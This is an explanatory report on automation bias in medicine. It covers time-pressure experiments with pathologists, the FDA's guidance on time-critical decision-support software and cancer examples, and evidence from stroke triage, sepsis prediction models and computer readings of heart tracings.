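The countdown made no difference to how often automation bias occurred. But 280 estimates per condition is few for such an uncommon event, and the true rate under the countdown could plausibly be about four percentage points higher or lower than the measured rate. Reliably detecting a rise from 7% to 10% would have required roughly 1,350 estimates per condition.

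The errors were about eight points larger on average under the countdown, so the researchers concluded that time pressure made the bias more severe. They did not test this difference statistically, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, treating the 38 answers as independent, suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance almost one time in five. The increase in reliance is firmer evidence, because the researchers tested it across all the experts and found it statistically significant (p = 0.017).

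Errors can grow without becoming more frequent. Suppose a sample contains 15% tumour cells. An expert alone estimates 20%, which is on the correct side of the threshold, and the AI estimates 60%. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Moving 41% of the way towards the AI's estimate would bring the expert to about 36%, and moving 48% of the way would bring them to about 39%. Both results cross the threshold and count as one case of automation bias, but the error made under the countdown is about three points larger.

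This extra weight cannot explain the whole eight-point gap. Even if the expert and the AI were 100 points apart, raising the weight by 0.07 would move the final answer by only seven points. Some of the rest may come from chance and from the experts' own poorer judgement when they had only a few seconds to look.

An estimate of 39% is no worse than 36% for the sequencing decision, because the sample wrongly seems suitable either way. But other molecular tests have different thresholds, so a larger overestimate could make a sample seem suitable for more tests. Testing a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment.

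The AI still helped the hurried experts overall. With its advice and a countdown, their average error was 12.23 points, compared with 13.55 when they worked alone without a countdown. Relying more on software under pressure may therefore be a good decision for a doctor on average, even though the AI's mistakes do more damage.

### One experiment in three papers

The pathology results appear in several papers, which could make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 19 cases in each condition, and the 2026 paper extends that analysis. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) appears to use the same experiment to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief.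 The number of participants, their ages and the reliance figures all match.

In the confirmation-bias paper, experts working without a countdown were reluctant to move toward the AI's estimate when it differed from their own. When both estimates were wrong in the same direction, the experts' final answer stayed about 6.5 points from the AI's for every 10 points between the two estimates. With the countdown, they moved closer to the AI's estimate, ending about 5.6 points away.

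The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that it seemed to weaken the bias. That result may be the same rise in reliance on the AI, measured in another way. An expert who moves closer to the AI whatever it suggests will also seem less attached to her first opinion. In practice, greater reliance could remove a simple safeguard, because disagreement with the software often prompts a doctor to look again.

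The countdown's effect on reliance was small compared with differences between people. The researchers grouped the experts by years of experience, in bands such as 5 to 10 years and 10 to 15 years. Reliance was about 0.06 lower with each step up to a more experienced band, the same amount that the countdown added.

### How hard the advice is to check

The mechanism predicts that a deadline will matter most when a check would fit into the normal time but not into the shortened time. Suppose a doctor has two minutes for a decision in a clinic and 20 seconds in an emergency:

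- Comparing a drug with the patient's list of allergies takes 5 seconds, so the doctor can do it in either place.
- Comparing a dose with the patient's kidney function takes a minute, so the doctor can do it only in the clinic.
- Reading the trials behind a cancer drug takes three hours, so the doctor can't do it in either place.

An experiment that used only the allergy check or only the trials might show no effect from time pressure, even if the mechanism is real. This could partly explain why the pathologists' rate stayed steady. Counting the cells would have been the most accurate way to check the AI, but it is too slow for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye even when nobody is timing them.

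In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed research on how the difficulty of verifying advice affects automation bias. Many researchers had thought of the bias as a problem of multitasking, as in a cockpit. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. They linked the bias to the mental effort that a decision demands. If they are right, a doctor with enough time might still skip a check because it is tiring. However, few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

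*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which researchers made some prescribing tasks more complex and interrupted participants during others. Neither change affected the number of automation bias errors, which is evidence against a simple link between effort and the bias. Interruptions are a common form of pressure on a ward, so the result also weakens the case that any kind of busyness makes the bias worse.

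Goddard's prescribing study did not directly test time pressure. Her 2014 article appears to report the experiment in her 2012 thesis, since Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes the same set-up, with 20 invented prescribing cases. In the thesis, 26 British general practitioners chose a prescription for each case, saw the software's advice and could then change their answer. They changed 22.5% of their decisions. In 13.1% of all decisions they corrected a mistake, and in 5.2% they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

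Goddard wrote that she could not investigate time pressure because too few doctors took part, so the 5.2% rate is not evidence for or against the FDA's claim. She suggested that the rate might be slightly lower than in earlier studies because the doctors worked online in their free time, with fewer distractions. But she had no hurried group for comparison, and she offered several other explanations.

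Goddard's results show that time alone is not enough to prevent automation bias. The doctors changed their answers about as often after wrong advice as after right advice. She suggests that people may be unable to tell good advice from bad if they see only the advice. When she later asked the doctors what mattered in the design of such software, they mentioned a rationale for the advice seven times, more than anything else, and speed once.

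### Fast people and hurried people

Some people work quickly whether or not they have a deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared different ways of presenting AI advice and measured accuracy, response time and over-reliance. People who over-relied more also tended to answer more quickly.

This link does not show that speed causes over-reliance. Accepting the answer on the screen saves time, so over-reliance may be the reason these people are fast. A hospital that found more automation bias among its fastest doctors could not conclude that longer appointments would help, because the doctors might accept the advice just as quickly and use the extra minutes for something else.

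The researchers also varied the time pressure and called their results mixed. People over-relied more and answered faster when the AI's advice came first than when they received it in other ways, but only under time pressure. The effect of time pressure may therefore depend on when the advice arrives, since a person who sees it first can save time by not forming their own opinion.

How often the advice came first also affected over-reliance. Without time pressure, participants who got the advice first on only some questions over-relied on it more than those who got it first on every question. The researchers call this a scarcity effect.

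### When hurried people ignore the advice

Advice also takes time to read, so a person in a hurry may skip it. In Boussemart's experiment, several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the new orders arrived, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Some others refused to use it because they didn't know how its algorithm worked and thought they could do better by hand.

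Earlier experiments outside medicine had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues, in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, in which they relied on it less. The invented example from the start of this section can produce either result, depending on what doctors do with the advice they don't check.

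| For 100 wrong suggestions | Checked | Accepted unchecked | Ignored | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with time | 70 | 30 | 0 | 44 |
| Hurried doctors who accept the rest | 30 | 70 | 0 | 76 |
| Hurried doctors who ignore some advice | 30 | 30 | 40 | 36 |

The doctors in the bottom row follow the fewest wrong suggestions, but they would also ignore good advice. If the AI also made 900 correct suggestions and they ignored 40% of those, they would handle 360 cases without its help. If they were right 80% of the time on their own, they would get 72 of those cases wrong. A researcher who counted only commission errors would miss these mistakes and might conclude that hurry reduces automation bias.

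Whether hurried acceptance does harm depends on how accurate the software is. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people used a highly reliable aid. When they had enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

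The studies also measured different things. Boussemart's team counted requests for a plan, while Rosbach's measured how often people changed right answers to wrong ones and how far they moved towards the advice. People can rely more on a system by all of these measures and still make better decisions, so the results conflict less than the headline findings suggest.

### Urgent patients and long queues

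A doctor may have little time to check an AI's advice because the patient's condition is getting worse, as in a stroke, or because there are 40 other patients to see. Checking delays that patient's treatment in the first case and the other patients' care in the second.

When a patient is in danger, checking the AI's advice delays that patient's treatment. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, and the delay would seriously harm 10 of 1,000 patients. If the AI is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 and a check catches 80% of its errors, checking spares 40 patients the wrong treatment, which is probably worth the delay. If the AI is wrong about only five, checking spares four patients while the delay still harms 10, so checking does more harm than good, assuming that a wrong treatment is about as harmful as a late one. A doctor who is short of time and acts on such accurate advice without checking it is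 not necessarily showing automation bias.

When time pressure comes from workload, the patient could safely wait, but checking the AI's output takes time from other patients or from the doctor's evening. A hospital can reduce this pressure by hiring staff or giving each doctor fewer cases, but in an emergency such as a stroke, the patient's condition can still worsen while the doctor checks.

The experiments do not reproduce either situation well. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a pathologist's deadlines usually come from the number of specimens, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with 60 slides can spend five seconds on an easy one and five minutes on a hard one. The countdown prevented this, so it may have exaggerated the harm on difficult images. Participants also worked under it for only ten images at a time, so the experiment could not measure the effect of a long,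 tiring day. The sudden change of orders in Boussemart's simulation is more like an emergency, but no real lives depended on the outcome.

Evidence from real emergencies would be hard to interpret because time pressure rarely occurs without other possible causes of automation bias. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is especially pronounced under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and where the software's design encourages people to accept its answer. A doctor treating a patient who arrives unconscious with an unusual illness may face all three at once. If the doctor then follows bad advice from the software, that case alone can't show how much the lack of time contributed.

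The FDA's rule on time-critical decisions addresses time pressure from the patient's condition. A developer usually knows in advance whether its software is for an urgent decision, but it cannot know how many patients will be waiting when a doctor uses it. Software that recommends a long-term treatment for high blood pressure can therefore meet Criterion 4 on the assumption that the doctor has time to review its reasoning, even if many doctors who use it have two minutes per patient.

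## Which decisions does the FDA treat as urgent, and is cancer care among them?

The FDA treats a decision as urgent when the clinician will probably have to act before having time to review the basis of the software's advice. It sets no general time limit, so developers have to infer from its examples which decisions count as urgent. The agency does not class cancer diagnosis or the choice of a cancer drug as urgent in general, although people with cancer can have emergencies.

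### Three pairs of examples

In its 2026 guidance, the FDA pairs software that qualifies for enforcement discretion with similar software that does not. In three of the pairs, the difference is how urgent the decision is.

| Qualifies for enforcement discretion | Does not qualify |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
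| Recommends conservative treatment or a referral to a spine surgeon for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain caused by trauma or another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan the operation | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

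The two cardiovascular programs are the clearest example, because they use the same patient information and differ only in the period they cover. A doctor who learns that a patient has a high long-term risk can read the evidence before the next appointment. If the patient may have a heart attack tonight, the doctor can't wait that long. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, said at a town hall for developers in March 2026 that the 24-hour program fails Criterion 4 because the clinician has too little time to consider the basis of its recommendation, according to the FDA's transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

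The transplant pair is less useful for locating the line, because the two programs also differ in their data and purpose. Near real-time measurements could count as a pattern, which would make the second program a device under Criterion 1 no matter how much time the doctor had. But in their town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give only Criterion 4 as the reason it fails.

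### Stroke, sepsis and heart attacks

The FDA also lists software that remains a device because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. Its examples include programs that:

- detect a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and alert a clinician;
- use electrocardiogram reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack;
- use a radiologist's score of a brain scan to indicate whether to start a particular drug for a suspected stroke;
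- indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre.

These programs use reports and other medical information, so they can meet Criteria 1 and 2. But they fail Criteria 3 and 4, so they cannot qualify for enforcement discretion.

A less obvious example is software that uses daily readings, such as heart rate and blood pressure, to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to be hospitalized. The FDA calls this time-critical but does not say how far ahead the software predicts. Heart failure often worsens over several days, so a doctor might have time to review the readings and call the patient.

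The list also doesn't reliably show which decisions are not urgent. One program analyses brain scans to distinguish a stroke caused by a clot from one caused by bleeding. Doctors need that answer quickly, because a drug that dissolves clots can make bleeding worse. Yet the FDA says only that the program fails Criteria 1, 2 and 3, and tells readers to assume that software meets any criterion the FDA does not mention. The FDA probably saw no need to discuss urgency, because failing those three criteria already made the program a device.

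### Why there is no time limit

At an FDA webinar in October 2022, Mark Sendak of Duke asked whether the agency had a number of hours or days in mind as the cut-off for an urgent decision. He pointed out that developers can choose how far ahead their software predicts, so they could make that period longer than a clinician needs to read the relevant literature. Brendan O'Leary, an FDA official, replied that there was no single cut-off, because urgency depends on the condition, the part of the health system and other factors.

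The 2026 guidance still has no time cut-off, and the 24 hours in the cardiovascular example should not be read as one. Deoras told the town hall that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail Criterion 4. He gave no example, but suppose a program predicts at 9 a.m. that a patient is likely to vomit after chemotherapy that afternoon. The harm is only hours away, but the doctor has the morning to check the evidence for an anti-sickness drug.

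A longer prediction period would not necessarily make a decision less urgent. If a program predicts a stroke within the next week but the patient needs treatment today, the doctor has no more time to check the prediction than if the program had predicted a stroke within 24 hours.

According to the FDA, software for acute care, including risk scores for patients in intensive care, is not automatically a device. An alert can also fall outside regulation if it meets all four criteria, which includes giving the clinician enough time to consider its basis.

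This flexible approach makes medical sense because some advice takes much longer to check than other advice. But it gives developers little guidance for cases between the 24-hour and 90-day examples. A developer who is unsure can ask the FDA to determine whether its product is a device.

### The cancer examples

In its examples, the FDA classifies some cancer software as a medical device and some as exempt. This table lists software as exempt on the assumption that it also meets any criteria the example does not address.

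| What the software does | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer that a pathologist has confirmed | Exempt | It gives options based on medical information |
| Suggests more frequent mammograms or an added ultrasound, based on family history, earlier results and a genetic test | Exempt | It gives options based on medical information |
| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies | Exempt | The clinician can review the studies |
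| Creates a radiotherapy plan from a patient's scans | Device | It analyses images and gives a treatment directive |
| Judges from an image whether a skin lesion is malignant | Device | It analyses an image and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Recommends treatments from a file of genetic variants | Device | It analyses a pattern |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram | Device | It discloses too little about its basis |

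Two programs that help choose a cancer drug can differ in legal status because they use different data. In some lung cancers, a mutation in the EGFR gene makes certain drugs effective. Software that lists the approved drugs after a doctor enters the result of an FDA-authorised EGFR test can be exempt. Software that uses a file of genetic variants from a DNA sequencer is a device, even if it recommends the same drugs and the doctor has a week to decide.

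The same distinction applies to reports on scans and tissue samples. Software that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis can qualify for enforcement discretion, but software that analyses the image to produce those findings cannot. Mondaq describes two products that analyse images, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft reports from chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. Both received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in 2026, which can speed up development and review but is not permission to sell.

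The FDA gives an example of software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient. It says this use is not time-critical and expects the clinician to have enough time and training to assess the studies behind the ranking. The software provides the full study reports and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether researchers assigned treatments at random. It also explains the ranking, identifies the studies that best match the patient and gives the warnings from each drug's label.

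The FDA does not consider the mammogram follow-up decision time-critical either, so the clinician has time to check the software's advice. But the software doesn't provide the information needed to do so. It doesn't make clear which information it takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report, or which factors most influenced its recommendations. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the software omits details of the training and test data, such as breast density and ethnicity.

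These two explicit statements are the best evidence that the FDA does not treat cancer diagnosis or drug choice as urgent in general. None of the cancer examples fails because of urgency, but the brain-scan example shows why that alone would be weak evidence. The position also fits ordinary cancer care. Patients often wait days or weeks between diagnosis and treatment, so an oncologist could read a study report overnight without putting most of them at risk.

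### One chemotherapy drug instead of a list

The FDA has become more permissive about software that names a single cancer drug. At the 2022 webinar, it gave the example of a program that used a patient's diagnosis and confirmed biopsy to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug. The FDA considered this program a device because it gave a specific treatment directive. The 2026 guidance omits that example and instead lists as exempt a program that uses the same information to tell the clinician that the patient belongs to a group for which a chemotherapy drug is approved.

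Deoras said the new example meets Criteria 1, 2 and 3, so it does not need enforcement discretion if it also meets Criterion 4. The legal difference is between "give this drug" and "this drug's label covers this patient". A doctor who sees only one drug's name might respond to both messages in the same way, even though a label shows only that the drug is approved for such patients, and another approved drug may suit this patient better.

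### Cancer emergencies

Some cancer emergencies are as urgent as a stroke. The FDA gives no example of software for them, but its other examples suggest how it would treat such software.

Chemotherapy can reduce the number of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. A patient with too few can become dangerously ill from an infection within hours, and a fever may be the only sign. Doctors aim to give antibiotics within about an hour, usually before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. Software that warned of sepsis in these patients would closely resemble the FDA's example of a sepsis alarm, so it would fail Criterion 4. A program that recommends an antibiotic can qualify for enforcement discretion, but probably not if its developer intends it for feverish patients on chemotherapy.

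Cancer that spreads to the spine can press on the spinal cord and cause permanent paralysis. The patient needs an urgent scan and often steroids, followed by radiotherapy or surgery. Software that recommends care for this condition would resemble the acute back pain program, which fails Criterion 4.

Early on, however, the patient may have only had weeks of back pain, and a doctor might use software for chronic back pain. If the software recommends painkillers and exercise, and the doctor accepts this without asking about new weakness in the legs, the delay could leave the patient unable to walk. The software could still qualify for enforcement discretion, because its legal status depends on the use its developer intends, not on how urgent one patient's case is.

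Surgeons sometimes need to know whether tissue is cancerous before they finish an operation. A pathologist freezes a sample, cuts a thin slice and examines it under a microscope while the patient is still under anaesthetic. Software that analyses an image of the slice is a device under Criterion 1 whether or not the decision is urgent. The urgency does mean that the pathologist has only minutes to question the software's result.

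Choosing a cancer drug can be urgent too. Acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, can cause fatal bleeding within days, so doctors start the drug tretinoin as soon as they suspect the disease, before genetic tests confirm it. A program designed to recommend that first treatment would support an urgent decision, unlike the FDA's ranked list of chemotherapy drugs.

### Hurried work that is not urgent

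Much routine cancer work is rushed only because clinicians have a heavy workload, and the FDA's rule on urgent decisions does not cover that kind of time pressure. A radiologist may have many screening mammograms to read, and an oncologist may have a full clinic, but an hour's delay would rarely harm their patients.

Software can meet Criterion 4 when a decision is not urgent, even if the doctors using it are short of time. Suppose a team of specialists has two hours to discuss 30 cancer patients, or four minutes for each. For one patient, the software ranks three drugs and links to a study report on each. Each report takes 20 minutes to read, so nobody has time to read all three during the meeting, but the patient can safely wait until next week. Unlike a stroke team, these specialists could ask one doctor to read the reports beforehand.

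## What has happened with AI alerts in emergency care?

Wrong computer readings of heart tracings have changed doctors' decisions in experiments, and doctors in ordinary practice have left such readings uncorrected. There is less evidence on stroke and sepsis alerts because researchers have mostly measured the software's accuracy, not what clinicians do when it is wrong. This table shows how each tool can lead to errors.

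| | Stroke flag | Sepsis score | Heart-tracing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A notice that a brain scan may show a blocked artery | A risk score, often with an alert above a set level | A diagnosis printed with the tracing |
| Who acts on it | The stroke team and the radiologist | Nurses and doctors | The doctor who reads the tracing |
| Commission error | The team prepares to remove a clot that isn't there | The doctor treats sepsis in a patient who doesn't have it | The doctor treats a heart attack that the machine wrongly reported |
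| Omission error | The team stands down because no flag arrived | The nurse doesn't reassess a worsening patient because no alert arrived | The doctor overlooks a problem that the printout doesn't mention |

### Stroke software and the missing flag

A blockage in one of the brain's large arteries causes many strokes. Brain tissue dies while the artery stays blocked, so a patient whose scan waits in a radiologist's queue can lose speech or movement. Triage software analyses scans as they arrive. If it detects a possible blockage, it notifies a list of clinicians and the scan moves up the queue.

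The FDA first classified this type of software in February 2018 and later wrote the decision into its regulations (FDA, 2020). Under the definition, which Innolitics reproduces, the software may not mark a location on the image or remove any scan from the queue, and clinicians continue to read every scan as usual. A radiologist who receives a flag therefore still has to find the blockage.

The regulation also sets special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, the developer must test the algorithm's accuracy and how well it triages, such as whether clinicians review flagged scans sooner. The developer must also break the results down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. These tests would not show whether a stroke team becomes less vigilant when no flag arrives.

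In April 2022, the FDA warned health care providers about this problem in a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. The software flags scans that may show a blockage in a large artery in the brain. Information from real-world use suggested that some providers did not know it was only for prioritising scans. The agency warned that using it for diagnosis could lead to missed strokes, injury or death. It told providers that the software cannot rule out a blockage and that a physician must still interpret every scan.

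A missing flag does not exclude a stroke, because the software can miss a blockage in an artery it was designed to check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a blockage, and the software flags 90 of them along with 45 normal scans. Of the 865 unflagged scans, 10 show a blockage, or about 1%. A clinician who assumes that unflagged scans show no blockage will usually be right, so it is easy to fall into this habit without noticing.

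The software may also not be designed to check the artery in question. If the developer tested it only on arteries at the front of the brain, a missing flag gives no information about arteries at the back. The FDA advised providers to check the labelling or ask the manufacturer which arteries the software covers.

A missed blockage can also cause harm without automation bias, because unflagged scans wait longer when the software moves flagged ones up the queue. The 10 patients in the example could wait behind 135 others even if every clinician used the software as the FDA recommends.

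Vivek Bansal, a physician, told Diagnostic Imaging that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do what is right for the patient under tight time constraints. This is one doctor's opinion, but it matches the FDA's later concern about urgent decisions. A stroke specialist on the notification list may see the AI alert before the radiologist has reported on the scan, and waiting for that report delays treatment.

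The FDA also writes in its letter that prioritising suspected cases can improve workflow. An earlier review helps the patient only if the later steps are quick too. Reading a scan ten minutes sooner does little for a patient who then waits an hour for an ambulance to another hospital that can remove the clot. The FDA updated the letter in July 2023 to add a study of how the software performs in practice, and left its recommendations unchanged.

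### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is hard to recognise early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarises a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, published by Karandeep Singh and colleagues in 2021. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh's team found 0.63.

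The model triggered alerts for nearly one in five patients, and an alert had only a 12% chance of being right. It still missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time, so the model gave useful new information about roughly 7% of them.

Singh explained that Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when, although clinicians most need alerts for the cases they have not recognised.

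These results no longer apply to hospitals that have moved to Epic's second version, released in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But Epic reported that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the old model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

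Wong and colleagues compared the hospitals by setting the alert level at each one so that the new model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. Depending on the hospital, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. A doctor who gave antibiotics to all of them would treat roughly three to seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it, though some of those without it might need antibiotics for another infection.

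The 60% figure also leaves out some of the sickest patients. Without a blood count, the model is unreliable in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the result was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Of every 100 patients with sepsis there, about 42 triggered an alert in time. Another 30 had no reliable score and 28 had a score that was too low, so a nurse who waited for the alert would have had no prompt for 58 patients.

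Automation bias could make a sepsis model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient's organs were failing and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model raises a false alert for a patient with failing kidneys, and a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics because of it, the patient may count as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

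Alerts from the new model may give clinicians more time. When the model was right, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the hospital, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The study did not test whether the alerts led to earlier treatment or saved lives. *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, a randomised trial cited by Wong and colleagues, tested a warning system for both doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department. Including pharmacists makes sense because an early alert helps only if someone also prepares and gives the drug sooner.

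### The sepsis software that the FDA authorised

In April 2024, the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. It was the first AI sepsis tool the agency had authorised, according to MedTech Dive, although hospitals were already using others without FDA review. The tool uses up to 22 items from the patient's record to calculate a risk score and place the patient in one of four risk categories. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reports an area under the curve of 0.81 in a study of 746 patients at three hospitals.

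Epic's model scores patients whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctor already suspects it and has ordered a blood culture, so the doctor doesn't depend on the software to raise the possibility. The greater danger is a falsely low score, which might lead the doctor to make a commission error by delaying antibiotics.

In its order, FDA (2024) named over-reliance as one of the risks of this type of software. The developer must:

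- show that the intended users can use the software safely and interpret its results correctly where they work;
- display the information needed to interpret each result, including a summary of how the software performed in clinical tests;
- state on the label that nobody should use the output as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis;
- monitor the software's performance after it goes on sale and tell users how well it is currently working.

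The first requirement is the closest to a test of automation bias, but a doctor can interpret a score correctly and still trust it too much. The monitoring covers the software's own performance. A developer could therefore meet all four requirements without counting how often doctors follow a wrong score.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts because so many are false. It is a form of under-reliance, but it can look like an omission error because the patient goes untreated in both cases. In alarm fatigue, however, the clinician ignored a prompt from the software.

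Wong and colleagues found that 13% of the patients who triggered an alert at the University of Michigan had sepsis. A nurse there who dismissed every alert would miss the 13 patients in 100 who needed help but would be right about the other 87 or so, so dismissing alerts could become a habit.

Checking every alert takes a lot of time. The new model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin in the next 12 hours. If each alert took five minutes (an illustrative figure), staff would spend roughly two to three hours per case.

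Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were false. Raising the alert threshold would also reduce false alerts, but the software would miss more patients. Only a more accurate model or better information about the patient can reduce both false alerts and missed patients.

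A clinician can suffer from alarm fatigue and automation bias at once. A nurse may ignore most sepsis alerts but still find it reassuring when a patient has none. Her distrust of the alerts doesn't protect patients from omission errors, because those occur when the software gives no alert.

Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) also distrusted computer readings of heart tracings, and some had learned early in their training to ignore these readings. One described a machine that reported a serious type of heart attack that the clinician could not find on the tracing, which made the decision more stressful. Even clinicians who say they ignore the computer may therefore find it hard to dismiss an alarming diagnosis.

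### Experiments with heart tracings

Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, tested how much a computer's reading influences doctors. Thirty junior doctors at a Czech hospital, half of them training in cardiology, each read 100 tracings three times: once with no suggestion, once with a single suggested diagnosis that was wrong for half the tracings, and once with four suggestions that always included the correct diagnosis.

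When the single suggestion was wrong, the cardiology trainees agreed with it 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of these doctors might have made the same mistakes unaided, but both groups did worse with wrong suggestions than with none. When the suggestion was right, the doctors agreed with it almost 90% of the time. The researchers set no time limit, so a deadline cannot explain the errors.

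This experiment is also relevant to the FDA's 2022 claim that a single output is riskier than a list. The doctors were more accurate overall with four suggestions than with one, and Novotny and colleagues recommend showing several. But the comparison favoured the list because the right diagnosis was always on it, whereas half the single suggestions were wrong. The doctors also saw the lists last, after reading the same tracings twice.

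*Automation bias in medicine* (2018) reports that wrong readings reduced accuracy by 43% among cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. Like the Czech experiment, it covers 9,000 readings made under the same three conditions, so it is probably a second analysis of that experiment rather than independent evidence.

A wrong computer reading can also affect treatment without changing the diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 doctors in training a short case and the same heart tracing. Some copies had a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a dangerous lack of blood to the heart muscle, and the others had none. The false reading did not significantly affect how the doctors interpreted the tracing, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart,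 compared with 10% of those who didn't.

Some doctors in both groups mistakenly saw ischaemia in the tracing. Of these, 54% recommended the procedure when the computer agreed with them, compared with 25% when there was no computer reading. The false reading may have acted as a second opinion that made them confident enough to treat. The diagnoses alone would have shown no automation bias. The experiment used only one tracing, so the effect could be larger or smaller with others.

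Recent studies describe ordinary use but cannot measure the bias as directly. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) found that about 39% of computer readings were wrong in a sample of 526 patients. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025), doctors changed about 30% of 159,630 readings. The difference between these figures does not measure automation bias, because the studies covered different patients and a doctor may change a reading that was already right.

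The second study offers some clues about which doctors accept the computer's reading. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of readings, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. Doctors also made more changes outside normal working hours. If tired doctors simply accepted the computer's reading, we would expect fewer changes at those times, though patients who need a tracing at night may have more complicated heart problems.

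### Tracing harm to automation bias

The clearest evidence from real patients comes from primary care in Sweden. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the records of 988 patients whose ECGs had been labelled by software as showing one of these two irregular heart rhythms. The label was wrong for 89 patients, and doctors did not correct it for 36 of them. Twelve patients received blood thinners they should not have had.

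These figures separate the software's mistakes from the doctors' failure to correct them, but automation bias may not explain all 36 uncorrected cases. Some doctors may have studied the tracing carefully and reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own, and the records cannot show what they would have decided without the software's label.

The FDA's stroke letter is weaker evidence because it contains no incident count or description of a particular patient. It also suggests a different cause, which is that doctors mistakenly believe the software is designed to rule out strokes. Clear instructions might correct that belief. In automation bias, a doctor looks less carefully at an unflagged scan despite knowing that the software can miss strokes.

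Singh's study of Epic's first model shows that the software was weak, but not that doctors relied on it. Doctors may have caught some of the patients the software missed. Suppose one of the missed patients died after a nurse failed to reassess him. The nurse may have taken the lack of an alert as reassurance, but she may also have been busy with another emergency, or the patient may have looked well until an hour before he collapsed.

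To blame automation bias, an investigator would need evidence that the nurse would have acted differently without the software. Southern and Arnsten could estimate the effect of their false reading because they had a similar group of doctors who never saw it. A hospital investigating a single death has no such group, and its records will usually show only what the software displayed and what the staff did next.

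## How does automation bias appear in cancer diagnosis?

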